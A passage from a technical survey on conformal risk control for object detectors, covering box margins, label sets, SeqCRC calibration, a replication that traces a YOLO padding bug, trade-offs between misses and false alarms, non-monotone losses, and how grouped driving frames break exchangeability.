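All the margins above are based on matched pairs, so they leave out missed objects, as do the object-level guarantees discussed earlier. If a detector finds 60% of the pedestrians and its margins contain 90% of those, it fully encloses only 54% of the pedestrians present, even though the reported coverage is 90%.

Reporting coverage this way can also make a worse detector look better. Raising the confidence threshold removes the faint and half-hidden objects, whose boxes tend to fit poorly. The remaining pairs then need smaller margins, so the boxes look more precise while the system misses more people. Cyusa Mukama lists the restriction to detected objects as a limitation of the copula method.

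The 2023 railway-signal study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, partly accounted for missed objects. It used 3,414 images from a camera in the driver's cab and kept boxes above a fixed confidence of 0.3. According to Taylor and colleagues, it tried losses that average over all signals in an image. With one of these, the limit applies to the share of each signal's area left uncovered, so a box that cuts off a few pixels adds little to the loss.

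The softer loss allowed much smaller boxes. Enlargement is usually measured by box stretch, the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original area, which is roughly the factor by which each side grows. For the detector DiffusionDet, the stretch was 9.83 when boxes had to contain whole signals and 1.56 when only the uncovered area was limited. But a margin can recover a missed signal only if a neighbouring box grows over it, and it can't help in an image with no boxes. For two of the three pretrained detectors in the study, no margin could meet the limit.

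Class labels add a difficulty if each class has its own margin, because the detector may apply the margin of the wrong class. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, first calibrate a set of labels and then make the box intervals wide enough for every class in that set. A vehicle with the label set {car, truck} gets intervals wide enough for either class. This extends the guarantee to objects that the detector found but misclassified. If the set omits the true class with probability at most 5%, and the intervals for the true class fail with probability at most 5%, the probability that either error occurs is at most 10%.

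On COCO, the method's intervals covered 88% of boxes, against a target of 90%. A deep ensemble, which estimates uncertainty from how much several networks disagree, covered 21%. Both figures exclude objects the detector missed.

### Sets of labels

Two common methods turn class probabilities into a label set. LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier", includes every label whose probability reaches a calibrated cut-off. This method produced the set {pedestrian, cyclist} in the first section. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), the other method, adds labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability passes a calibrated level.

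LAC and APS differ most when the network is unsure. Suppose five labels have a probability of 0.2 each. LAC with a cut-off of 0.25 returns an empty set, while APS with a level of 0.9 returns all five labels. An empty set always counts as an error, but the guarantee allows a few errors, so LAC sets can average less than one label.

A large set of labels is of little use to a driver. AR-CP, a method for augmented-reality displays by Taylor and colleagues, replaces a large set with the broader category that its labels share. This reduced the average set from 6.16 labels to 1.00 at 90% coverage. The resulting label is easier to read but less specific.

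### Calibrating three settings on the same images

A complete system has to choose a confidence threshold, a margin and a label cut-off. Running CRC three times on the same calibration images is not enough, because the threshold determines which boxes the margin applies to, and the first run fits that threshold to the calibration images but not to the new image. The new image is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images in the second run. Calibrating the margin on separate images would solve this, but it would require splitting the labelled data. SeqCRC, the method of Andéol and colleagues, avoids the split by computing two confidence settings.

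As before, let λ be one minus the confidence threshold, so that a larger λ keeps more boxes.

1. For every λ, compute three mean losses over the *n* calibration images: the confidence loss, the localisation loss with the largest permitted margin, and the classification loss with the largest permitted label sets. Let $\tilde R(\lambda)$ be the largest of the three.
2. Find two confidence settings:

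$$\lambda_+ = \min\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n\tilde R(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha_{\text{cnf}}\Big\}, \qquad \lambda_- = \min\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n\tilde R(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha_{\text{cnf}}\Big\}.$$

3. Keep the boxes selected by $\lambda_-$ and use the ordinary CRC rule to find the smallest margin that meets the localisation limit $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$. Separately, find the smallest label sets that meet the classification limit $\alpha_{\text{cls}}$.
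4. On new images, select the boxes with $\lambda_+$, then apply the margin and the label rule from step 3.

The two settings differ only in the loss assumed for the unseen image, which is the worst possible value, *B*, for $\lambda_+$ and zero for $\lambda_-$. In the earlier CRC example with 499 images and a limit of 0.1, the chosen threshold was 0.15. Suppose a threshold of 0.18 has a mean loss of 0.099. Its corrected loss is 0.1008 with the worst-case term, which is over the limit, and 0.0988 without it, which is under. The engineer would then calibrate the margins as if the threshold were 0.18, but deploy the detector at 0.15.

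Calibrating at the optimistic setting, 0.18, makes the margins larger and therefore more cautious, because the detector keeps fewer boxes and more objects lack a close one. The deployed detector runs at 0.15 and keeps at least as many boxes, so its losses cannot be higher, provided that they are monotone.

The proof again imagines a rule that knows the new image's labels. That rule would choose a confidence setting $\lambda_*$ from all *n* + 1 images, and because the unseen loss must lie between 0 and *B*,

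$$\lambda_- \le \lambda_* \le \lambda_+.$$

The imaginary rule then chooses a margin using $\lambda_*$. Neither of its choices depends on the order of the images, so the new image's expected localisation loss is at most $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$. SeqCRC chooses a margin at least as large, because it calibrates on the smaller set of boxes at $\lambda_-$. It also deploys at least as many boxes, so its expected loss is no higher. The same argument applies to the label sets.

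**The error budgets.** The limits for boxes and labels cannot be as strict as the confidence limit. Each must satisfy

$$\alpha_{\text{loc}},\ \alpha_{\text{cls}} \;\ge\; \alpha_{\text{cnf}} + \frac{B}{n+1}.$$

Step 1 ensures only that the largest margin brings the localisation loss down to about $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$. Step 2 adds its own allowance for the unseen image, so it might find no valid margin without the gap between $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$. With $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$ = 0.02, $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$ = 0.05 and losses of at most 1, the condition requires at least 33 calibration images. When Taylor and colleagues tested the code on 10 images, it correctly reported that there was no solution.

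An engineer usually wants both the box and the label to be right. The larger of two non-negative losses never exceeds their sum, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_{\text{loc}}, L_{\text{cls}})\big] \le \alpha_{\text{loc}} + \alpha_{\text{cls}}.$$

Limits of 0.05 each for the position and label losses give a joint limit of 0.1. The engineer can divide the total unequally but must choose the split before looking at the calibration data. The summed limit is too cautious when position and label errors affect the same images, because the joint loss is the maximum of the two losses rather than their sum. Including the confidence loss in the joint guarantee adds $\alpha_{\text{cnf}}$ to the limit.

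Unlike coverage of detected objects, these losses include every annotated object. SeqCRC pairs each object with the nearest remaining box, however far away, and allows several objects to share a box. A missed object therefore counts as a localisation error unless another box's margin reaches it. An image with objects but no remaining boxes receives the maximum loss.

### How matching breaks monotonicity

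Like CRC, SeqCRC requires monotone losses, but matching objects with boxes can break this condition. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 there is only one box, which fits a car exactly but has a probability of only 0.3 for the label "car". At 0.4 the detector adds a box 40 pixels to the right, with a probability of 0.6 for "car". If the rule matches objects with boxes by class probability, it now matches the car with the new box. With any margin below 40 pixels, the localisation loss then rises from 0 to 1.

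Pairing by the margin each box needs would prevent this, since a new box could replace the current one only if it needed a smaller margin. But the new box might contain the whole car and be labelled "bus", which would increase the classification loss. SeqCRC uses the same pairs for both tasks, so a pairing rule that works for one can still fail for the other.

Andéol and colleagues restore monotonicity with the repair described for CRC, which here replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one. In the example, the loss at 0.5 becomes 1 for every margin below 40 pixels, although the system would enclose the car perfectly at 0.5. The guarantee still holds, but the margins and label sets must be larger.

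This drawback is greatest when the original loss rises steeply at very low thresholds, where each object has hundreds of poor candidate boxes, because the repair carries that rise over to every higher threshold. Andéol and colleagues discard boxes scoring below 0.001 mainly for this reason.

### The COCO benchmark

Andéol and colleagues tested hundreds of combinations of losses, matching rules, margins and label sets with the detectors DETR and YOLOv8x. They used 2,500 images from COCO's validation set for calibration and another 2,500 for testing. Developers also use that validation set to select models, so the independence that the theorem assumes may not hold exactly.

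The localisation losses differ in strictness. The box-wise loss is the share of objects that are not completely inside their enlarged boxes. The pixel-wise loss is the average share of each object's area that lies outside its enlarged box. The thresholded loss is 1 if too few of an image's objects are completely inside their enlarged boxes, and 0 otherwise.

They also compared four matching rules. Hausdorff matching uses the margin score *s* from above. LAC matching uses one minus the probability of the true class. The mixed rule uses a weighted sum of the Hausdorff and LAC scores. The fourth rule is generalised IoU (GIoU), which extends IoU with a penalty for the empty space between two boxes.

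The table shows results for DETR with limits of 0.02 for confidence and 0.05 each for boxes and labels. All rows use the box-count-threshold loss, the pixel-wise loss, multiplicative margins and LAC label sets. The box-count-threshold loss kept 26.4 boxes per image. The joint risk is the mean of the larger of the two losses, with a limit of 0.1.

| Matching rule | Box stretch | Labels per box | Joint risk |
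|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 1.00 | 44.6 | 0.100 |
| LAC | 13.05 | 1.07 | 0.091 |
| Mixed | 1.00 | 13.4 | 0.094 |
| GIoU | 27.64 | 48.0 | 0.093 |

All four rows meet the joint limit, but none has both small margins and short label sets. Boxes with sides 13 times as long cover much of a typical photograph, and 45 labels are more than half of COCO's 80 classes. The histograms of set size had long tails across all combinations, with some boxes as large as the image.

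Hausdorff matching may produce small margins partly because of how it defines "nearest". Its score becomes more negative the further a box extends beyond an object, so a box around the whole scene counts as closer than one that fits tightly. Such a box needs no margin, but its class probabilities describe something else, which would explain the long label sets. In one test image, the rule paired a clock with a box labelled "book". A stretch close to 1 therefore shows that the boxes hardly grew, but they may still fit the objects poorly.

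GIoU matching failed on both counts, even though it resembles the usual way of pairing boxes in detection. Andéol and colleagues attribute this to the weak connection between GIoU and the losses that SeqCRC controls. That makes sense for the labels, since GIoU ignores class. But the box that overlaps an object best is usually a fairly close fit, so the weak connection alone doesn't seem to explain a stretch of almost 28, and monotonisation may have contributed.

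The choice of loss mattered less than the matching rule. With Hausdorff matching and additive margins, the stretch was 1.63 for the thresholded loss, 1.58 for the box-wise loss and 1.09 for the pixel-wise loss. Multiplicative margins reduced all three to 1.06 or less. But the pixel-wise loss gives a weaker guarantee because it allows objects to stick out slightly from their boxes. That may be acceptable for counting cars, but not for a system that must avoid every part of an obstacle.

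Small changes in the limits sometimes had large effects. When Andéol and colleagues raised the joint limit from 0.1 to 0.2 and the confidence limit to 0.03, the average label set for the mixed rule shrank from 13.4 labels to 0.9.

Inconsistent annotations also enlarged the sets. COCO's annotators sometimes marked each book on a shelf and sometimes the whole row, and in one image they labelled a statue as a person. A detector can't predict such choices, so a strict limit forces the method to enlarge every box to allow for them.

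YOLOv8x kept fewer boxes than DETR but needed much larger margins. With Hausdorff matching and the table's other settings, it kept 17.8 boxes per image with a stretch of 2.56. Andéol and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off between the number of boxes and their size.

### The replication

Taylor and colleagues published results that suggest a simpler explanation. They reran four of the 92 YOLOv8x configurations with the official code and the same image split.

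| Matching, localisation loss, margin and label sets | Stretch, published | Stretch, rerun | Labels, published | Labels, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff, pixel-wise, additive, APS | 3.87 | 1.30 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| LAC, pixel-wise, additive, LAC | 20.64 | 17.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, pixel-wise, multiplicative, LAC | 4.54 | 1.24 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Mixed, box-wise, additive, APS | 6.12 | 2.56 | 40.8 | 38.3 |

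The number of boxes, the label sets and the risks were close to the published values, but the stretch was smaller in all four cases. (The published columns come from a different version of the study than the benchmark figures above, and the versions sometimes disagree widely. For the third configuration, one gives 1.0 labels per box and the other 67.6. The rerun agrees with the second.)

Taylor and colleagues traced the difference to the code that converts YOLO's boxes back to the coordinates of the original photograph. YOLO software pads images with blank strips to reach a suitable size, but the conversion code rescales the boxes without subtracting the padding. For example, a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 tall needs 80 rows of padding above and below to make a square. A pedestrian between rows 100 and 200 of the photograph then appears between rows 180 and 280 of the padded image.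 Subtracting 80 would recover the right position, but the code multiplies by 480/640 instead. The resulting box runs from row 135 to row 210 and cuts off the top third of the pedestrian.

The error is small when the software processes one image at a time, because it adds little padding. When it processes several images of different shapes together, it pads them all to the same square. The same code gave an average precision of 45.1 with single images and 10.7 with batches of eight, compared with the published figure of 53.9 for YOLOv8x.

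To test the explanation, Taylor and colleagues repeated the third configuration with batches of eight, using 300 images for calibration and 300 for testing. The stretch rose from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54, while the number of boxes and the label sets barely changed. This is good evidence but not proof, because it comes from one configuration on a small sample. The original study also does not state its batch size, although the official tutorial uses batches of twelve. The code for DETR converts coordinates differently and does not have this error.

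If the explanation is right, the published YOLOv8x guarantees were still valid. The calibration and test images had boxes misplaced in the same way, so they remained exchangeable, and SeqCRC added enough margin to compensate. The published localisation risk for the third configuration was 0.049, within its limit of 0.05. It was 0.052 in the rerun with better-placed boxes, a difference that chance can easily produce.

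Testing the risk alone therefore could not have revealed the error. The size of the boxes did, although a large stretch could also have meant that YOLOv8x localises objects less well than DETR. A weak detector can be distinguished from a coding error by computing average precision on exactly the boxes that enter the calibration, as Taylor and colleagues did, and comparing it with the value published by the detector's developers.

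## What does a limit on missed objects cost in false alarms?

A limit on missed objects does not restrict how many surplus boxes a detector keeps. An engineer can usually meet the limit by lowering the confidence threshold, but a very low threshold makes the output almost useless. At a threshold of 0.001, Taylor and colleagues kept an average of 51 YOLOv8x boxes per COCO image, and 741 in one image.

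Two detectors can therefore have the same guarantee but differ greatly in usefulness. In the lung-nodule study, the same 10% limit on misses led to 2.25 false positives per scan on one set of scans and 118 on another. Among the conformal detection papers that Taylor and colleagues reviewed, only the lung-nodule study reported the number of false positives at its guaranteed recall. Andéol and colleagues reported how many boxes they kept, but not how many were false.

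### The price of a stricter limit

Sandireddy measured how many false alarms result from a limit on missed objects in fire detection by counting the images without fire or smoke that set off an alarm. The basic rule scores each image by the confidence of its highest-confidence box. A variant ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. The table gives average false alarm rates over 200 random splits.

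| Miss limit | YOLOv8n, all boxes | YOLOv8n, small boxes ignored | YOLOv5s, all boxes | YOLOv5s, small boxes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 19.1% | 6.9% | 21.9% |

For YOLOv8n with all boxes, tightening the limit from 10% to 5% raises false alarms by one percentage point, and tightening it from 5% to 1% raises them by almost seven. The few hardest images with fire or smoke often show only a distant flame or a thin plume, and the threshold has to fall almost to zero to catch them. Many other things also score above a threshold that low. YOLOv8n's worst false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

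Ignoring small boxes, which were sometimes the only evidence of a fire, doubled or tripled the false alarms at the 1% limit. This increase is not visible in the miss rates alone, because every combination in the table met its miss limit on average.

A camera that takes one picture a minute produces 1,440 a day. At the rates for YOLOv8n with all boxes, it would raise about 33 false alarms a day with a 5% miss limit and about 132 with a 1% limit. An ordinary camera might raise fewer, because many of the fire-free pictures in D-Fire show scenes that resemble fire or smoke.

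These false alarm rates are measurements without a guarantee, but an engineer can easily add one by fixing the threshold and then counting false alarms on new labelled images. If 23 of 1,000 independent new images without fire set off the alarm, the exact binomial bound puts the true rate below about 3.2% with 95% confidence. This bounds the false alarm rate at a threshold chosen to limit misses, but it does not help to find a threshold that meets limits on both misses and false alarms.

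### Why precision does not fit conformal risk control

Precision, the share of kept boxes that are correct, can rise or fall as the threshold drops, even though it seems the natural quantity to limit alongside misses. This invented example lists the five highest-scoring boxes in an image of three pedestrians, with running totals after each box.

| Score of added box | What it shows | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
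|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | pedestrian | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.83 | lamp post | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.74 | pedestrian | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.61 | pedestrian | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 | shadow | 3/5 | 1 | 2 |

Adding boxes never lowers recall, but precision can drop to 1/2, climb to 3/4 and drop again. The proof of conformal risk control (CRC) requires a loss that moves in only one direction as boxes are added, so it doesn't cover the share of false boxes (one minus precision).

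Monotonisation, the repair that SeqCRC uses, makes CRC valid but usually gives a useless bound. Raising the threshold is the cautious way to limit false boxes, so the repaired loss is the largest share of false boxes at the current threshold or any higher one. In the example, the repaired loss stays at 1/2 from the second box onwards, although the actual share falls to 1/4 after the fourth.

The problem is much worse when an image's highest-scoring box is false. When the threshold is just low enough to keep that box, the share of false boxes is 1, and the repaired loss stays at 1 for every lower threshold, even if the next nine boxes are correct. If this happens in a fifth of the images, the average repaired loss rises to at least 0.2 as the threshold falls. Repairing in the opposite direction doesn't help, because the worst value then comes from the lowest thresholds, where most boxes are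 false.

The number of false alarms is easier to control than their share. If boxes are matched in order from highest score to lowest, adding a box never reduces the number of false alarms, so CRC can raise the threshold until the expected number is low enough. However, the correction for the unseen image is larger because one image can contain many false alarms. With up to 300 boxes per image and 499 calibration images, the correction is 300/500 = 0.6, so a limit of two false alarms per image allows an average of only about 1.4 on the calibration images.

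CRC then gives a highest threshold for the miss limit and a lowest threshold for the false alarm limit. If the lowest is no higher than the highest, any threshold between them satisfies both calibrations. Otherwise, no threshold does, and the engineer must relax a limit, improve the detector or hand the images to a person. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) favours precision in a similar conflict over sets of labels. Its method strictly limits the number of wrong labels in a set but gives up the coverage guarantee.

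### Testing precision and recall together

*Learn then Test* does not need a monotone loss, so it can limit the share of false boxes along with the miss fraction. A threshold passes only if both measured risks are clearly below their limits. With 499 calibration images, a failure probability of 0.1, and limits of 0.1 on the miss fraction and 0.3 on the share of false boxes, even a single threshold chosen in advance passes under the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula only if its average miss fraction is at most 0.074 and its average share of false boxes is at most about 0.26. If a detector meets the first requirement only at thresholds of 0.08 or lower and the second only at thresholds of 0.2 or higher, no threshold passes. The method then certifies nothing, and the engineer learns before deployment that the calibration data cannot support both limits.

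Blot and colleagues guaranteed only precision in their follicle study. They drew their small calibration sets from 643 ovary slices from 92 mice. Among the settings certified for precision, they picked the one with the highest recall, but the procedure does not limit how many follicles the detector misses.

Thirty-five calibration slices were too few to certify a useful limit on misses at a failure probability of 0.001. Even if the slices had been independent and the detector had missed nothing in them, a single test could not have certified a miss fraction below 1 − 0.001^(1/35), or about 18%.

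The precision target is also lenient for a study meant to count follicles. A precision of 0.4 allows three false boxes for every two correct ones. If the detector also finds 80% of the follicles, it outputs twice as many boxes as there are follicles. That is acceptable if a biologist deletes the false ones, but not if the number of boxes is the final count.

Adding parameters can make a joint guarantee easier to meet, as the depth limit did for the follicles. *MultiRisk* (2025), which sets several score thresholds to meet several limits, describes Pareto Testing, a refinement of *Learn then Test* that concentrates on settings where no risk can improve without another getting worse. This helps little when a detector has only a confidence threshold, because lowering it reduces misses but adds false alarms, so few settings are clearly worse than another. With a suppression threshold or depth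 limit as well, many combinations produce both more misses and more false alarms than another combination, and the engineer can use separate labelled images to find and drop them before testing.

Varying the parameter between images can also reduce false alarms. Taylor and colleagues cite another study with Blot as first author, from 2025, whose method adjusts the CRC parameter to features of the image. With a recall target of 90%, the method raised precision in marking polyps from 39.5% to 45.7%.

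### Correcting the target for a non-monotone loss

*Learn then Test* gives a high-probability guarantee, which is stricter than some users need. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep CRC's weaker guarantee on the average but drop the monotonicity condition. They run the usual CRC rule over a fixed list of *m* settings with a stricter limit,

$$\alpha' = \alpha - D(m,n), \qquad D(m,n) = B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

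where *n* is the number of calibration images and *B* the largest possible loss.

Let Δ be the largest gap between the measured and the true risk at any of the *m* settings. CRC chooses a setting whose measured risk is at most α′, so its true risk is at most α′ + Δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap at one setting, and adding these chances over all *m* settings shows that Δ is at most *D*(*m*, *n*) on average. The expected loss on a new image is therefore at most α′ + *D*(*m*, *n*) = α.

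The proof requires independent calibration images, while ordinary CRC requires only exchangeable ones. It also requires the true average loss to be at most α′ at the last setting, which the rule uses if no setting passes. This condition is easier to satisfy than CRC's, which requires the loss at the most cautious setting to be at most α on every image.

Dropping monotonicity requires a larger calibration set. For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, *D* is 0.056 with 1,000 images and 0.018 with 10,000. A limit of 0.05 is impossible with 1,000 images because α′ would be negative. Reducing *D* to 0.005, a tenth of that limit, takes about 127,000 images. The number of settings matters much less. Doubling it to 200 raises *D* only to 0.059 with 1,000 images.

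Aldirawi and colleagues prove that in the worst case the excess risk of the CRC rule grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$. In their worst case, the losses at different settings are unrelated, so a search over *m* settings has *m* separate chances to find one that looks good by luck. Neighbouring thresholds of a detector keep nearly the same boxes, so a search over them is much less likely to find such a setting. The correction is therefore probably larger than most detectors need.

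They also give a smaller correction for losses that vary little between images. With 5,000 images, 200 settings and a standard deviation of at most 0.1 at every setting, the correction is 0.005 instead of 0.027. But the engineer must know an upper limit on the standard deviation in advance. An estimate from the calibration images doesn't give the same exact guarantee.

**The COCO experiment.** Aldirawi and colleagues tested the correction on a Faster R-CNN detector with a loss that combines misses and the number of boxes:

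$$L = 0.65 \times \text{miss fraction} + 0.35 \times \min\!\Big(\frac{\max(\text{boxes}-3,\,0)}{5},\,1\Big).$$

The second term is zero for up to three boxes and reaches its maximum at eight. The experiment used 200 confidence thresholds and a limit of 0.33, and was repeated on 3,000 random splits, each with 2,500 calibration images and 800 test images.

| Method | Splits with test risk above 0.33 | Boxes kept per image |
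|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRC | about 48% | 5.1 |
| CRC with corrected limit | about 1% | 8.7 |
| CRC with monotonised loss | about 2% | 12.6 |

The 48% is consistent with ordinary CRC's guarantee, which limits only the average risk. The average test risk was close to 0.33. When results scatter evenly around a limit, about half lie above it. The fire alarm with 999 calibration images exceeds its miss limit in about 48% of calibrations for the same reason, even though its loss is monotone. Measuring each risk on only 800 images adds to the scatter.

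The corrected rule exceeded 0.33 less often because its target was lower. For 200 settings and 2,500 images, *D* is about 0.037, so the target was about 0.29. Ordinary CRC with a limit of 0.29 would give the same result. The theorem for the corrected rule also limits only the average, so anyone who needs exceedances to be rare should use a high-probability guarantee.

The theorem's conditions also probably did not hold. The measured risk at the last setting was about 0.32, below the original limit but above the corrected one, and Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the stronger condition. The corrected rule's average test risk, about 0.31, was also above its target, which suggests that in many splits no threshold passed and the rule fell back on the last setting.

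The loss is a poor measure of false alarms because it penalises correct boxes as much as false ones. A detector that finds all ten people in a photograph and adds no false box has a loss of 0.35, which is above the limit, while one that finds half the objects and keeps at most three boxes has a loss of 0.325, which is within it. The experiment tests the mathematics of a non-monotone loss on real detections, but a detector that meets this limit may miss half the objects.

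Monotonisation needed more boxes than the correction on COCO, but it is not always the more conservative method. In a simulation with 10,000 calibration examples and a risk limit of 0.15, the average risk was 0.142 with monotonisation and 0.128 with the correction. Neither method exceeded the limit in any of 400 repetitions.

### Smaller corrections for well-behaved losses

Other work from 2026 replaces the worst-case correction with one that depends on how stable the calibration is. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* applies this idea to the polyp images, limiting the share of marked pixels that lie outside the polyp. This share is not monotone, but it changes smoothly, and with 500 calibration images the estimated correction was only 0.00007. *Learn then Test* was more conservative on the same task. The bootstrap estimates the stability correction by repeating the calibration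 on random resamples of the images, but this estimate has no finite-sample guarantee. On COCO, Aldirawi and colleagues found that a bootstrap correction still left about 45% of splits above the target.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from the safest setting and move towards bolder ones, stopping before the first that fails. This amounts to monotonising the average loss instead of the loss on each image. The difference matters because images have their worst losses at different thresholds. Suppose one image has a loss of 1 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, and another has a loss of 1 at 0.7 and 0 elsewhere. The average loss never exceeds 1/2, but monotonising each image's loss first gives an average of 1 at the bolder end.

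Prinster and colleagues tested the method on answers to medical questions, removing doubtful claims to limit the share of false claims among those kept. The method kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* or CRC with each loss made monotone, and often many more.

The guarantee allows the risk to exceed α by an amount that depends on how stable the chosen setting is and how steeply the loss can change. It requires the loss on each image to be continuous in the setting. Detectors don't meet this condition, because an image's precision jumps whenever the threshold passes the score of a box. Averaging over thousands of images makes the curve look smooth but doesn't remove the jumps on individual images. The proof therefore doesn't cover detectors, though the method may still work well for them.

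### Choosing the price first

Taylor and colleagues propose to make the price an input. The user states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. (This λ is a price, not the general caution setting of CRC, although a larger value again keeps more boxes.) The total cost of a set of decisions is then

$$\text{cost} = \lambda \times \text{missed objects} + \text{false alarms}.$$

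Suppose a box has probability *p* of being a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average. Discarding it risks a miss, at an average cost of λ*p*. Keeping it is the cheaper choice when 1 − *p* ≤ λ*p*, which gives the rule

$$\text{keep the box if } p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 10, the cutoff is a probability of 1/11, or about 9.1%. A box with a 20% chance of being real has an expected loss of 0.8 if kept and 10 × 0.2 = 2 if discarded, so the rule keeps it. A box with a 5% chance has an expected loss of 0.95 if kept and 0.5 if discarded, so the rule drops it. Only boxes right at the cutoff average ten false alarms per real object. Most kept boxes are more likely to be real, so the detector's overall ratio of false alarms to objects is much lower.

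Common tuning methods also imply a value of λ. In the training data of Taylor and colleagues, choosing the cut with the best F1 score corresponds to λ ≈ 1.8. An engineer who tunes this detector for F1 therefore accepts fewer than two false alarms to avoid a miss, which is probably too few if the missed object could be a pedestrian. Tuning for F2, which gives more weight to recall, corresponds to λ ≈ 6.2.

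The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the boxes given a probability of 9% are real. Raw confidence scores usually aren't calibrated. Taylor and colleagues estimate the probabilities with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The inputs include each box's score, its size, its overlap with stronger boxes and the network's internal outputs. They trained the model on 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 road images in the BDD100K dataset. On separate images from the same dataset, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.11 percentage points.

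In the foggy photographs of DAWN, however, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut were real, or about five false alarms for each real object (83/17) instead of ten. The rule therefore discarded boxes that the user would have wanted to keep, and missed more objects than the user's chosen trade-off justified.

Calibrated probabilities also give a running estimate of the number of false alarms without labels. If the detector keeps three boxes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected number of false alarms is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.3. This estimate is wrong whenever the probabilities are wrong and, like the keep rule, has no finite-sample guarantee.

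As of November 2026, Taylor and colleagues planned to add a guarantee by applying CRC to λ, but had no results. Raising λ keeps every existing box and may add more, so the miss fraction cannot rise. CRC would find the smallest λ that meets the miss limit, and the system would use this value or the user's own, whichever is larger.

The miss guarantee would hold even with badly calibrated probabilities, because CRC needs only a fixed score that ranks the boxes. The user's choice could not weaken the guarantee either, since it can only increase λ. But the user would control the number of false alarms accepted per avoided miss only when the chosen λ already meets the miss limit. If the user accepts 10 and CRC requires 60, the system runs at 60.

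## What do the guarantees assume about the data?

Conformal guarantees hold for any detector and any distribution of images, but they depend on assumptions about how engineers collect and use the calibration images. Ordinary practice can violate each of these assumptions even if deployment conditions never change.

| Assumption | How ordinary practice breaks it |
|---|---|
| The calibration images and the new image are exchangeable (or independent, for a high-probability guarantee). | The calibration images are successive frames from a few drives. |
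| The detector, loss, matching rule, suppression threshold and error limit do not depend on the calibration images. | Engineers choose them after comparing results on those images. |
| The same software processes the calibration images and the new image. | An update changes how the software resizes images or computes scores. |
| The labels show the objects that matter. | Annotators overlook faint or distant objects. |

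### Ten thousand frames from ten drives

Suppose a test car films ten drives, and an engineer labels 1,000 frames from each. A cyclist who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, and all the frames from a drive have the same route and camera and similar weather. The 10,000 frames therefore provide far less information about an eleventh drive than 10,000 images each from a different drive would.

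A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much less. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two frames from the same drive. With *K* drives of *m* frames each, the average loss is as uncertain as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. For ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 frames are worth about 99 independent images, and for ρ = 0.5 about 20. Labelling ten times as many frames per drive hardly helps, because the number can never exceed *K*/ρ.

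Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) adapt conformal prediction to grouped data in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. They assume that the groups are exchangeable, and so are the observations within each group. The observations as a whole need not be exchangeable, so ordinary split conformal prediction has no guarantee here. Their method gives each of *K* calibration groups a weight of 1/(*K* + 1), shared equally among its observations. The remaining 1/(*K* + 1) goes to an infinitely bad score that stands in for the new group. The threshold is the score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α.

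With ten drives, the infinite score has a weight of 1/11, or 9.1%, no matter how many frames the engineer labels. For any error limit below 9.1%, the threshold is infinite, which makes the guarantee useless. For a limit of 10%, the threshold must cover 99% of the weighted calibration scores, since 0.9 × 11/10 = 0.99. A finite threshold requires at least 19 drives for a limit of 5% and at least 99 for a limit of 1%.

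The same idea works for CRC if the loss is the average miss fraction over a whole drive and *n* is the number of drives. The drives must be exchangeable, but frames within a drive may depend on one another in any way. A high-probability guarantee also needs the drives to be independent. With only ten drives, even if the detector missed nothing, the engineer could certify with 95% confidence only that the average miss fraction is at most 26%. Treating the 10,000 frames as independent would give a limit of 0.03% from the same data.

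The correction makes the method conservative when there are few groups. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a target coverage of 80%, Lee and colleagues obtained 85.5% coverage with the correction and 76.6% without it. Using one random observation per group, which restores ordinary exchangeability, gave 81.8%, but the result varied more between calibrations because half of the calibration data went unused. With 50 calibration groups, all three methods were within 1.5 percentage points of the target.

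A few labelled observations from the new group can help. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses some of them to adapt the score to that group and the rest for calibration. But if an engineer has ten drives of 1,000 frames each and labels 100 frames of an eleventh, the infinite score in the paper's basic method still has a weight of about 9.5%. Any gain would have to come from the adapted score. The method also assumes that observations within a group are independent given the group, but successive frames are not independent in this way.

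A fixed camera that films one junction for months is an easier case, because each new frame continues the series that supplied the calibration frames. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, study a single stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. For a detector that treats each frame separately and was trained on other data, they prove that

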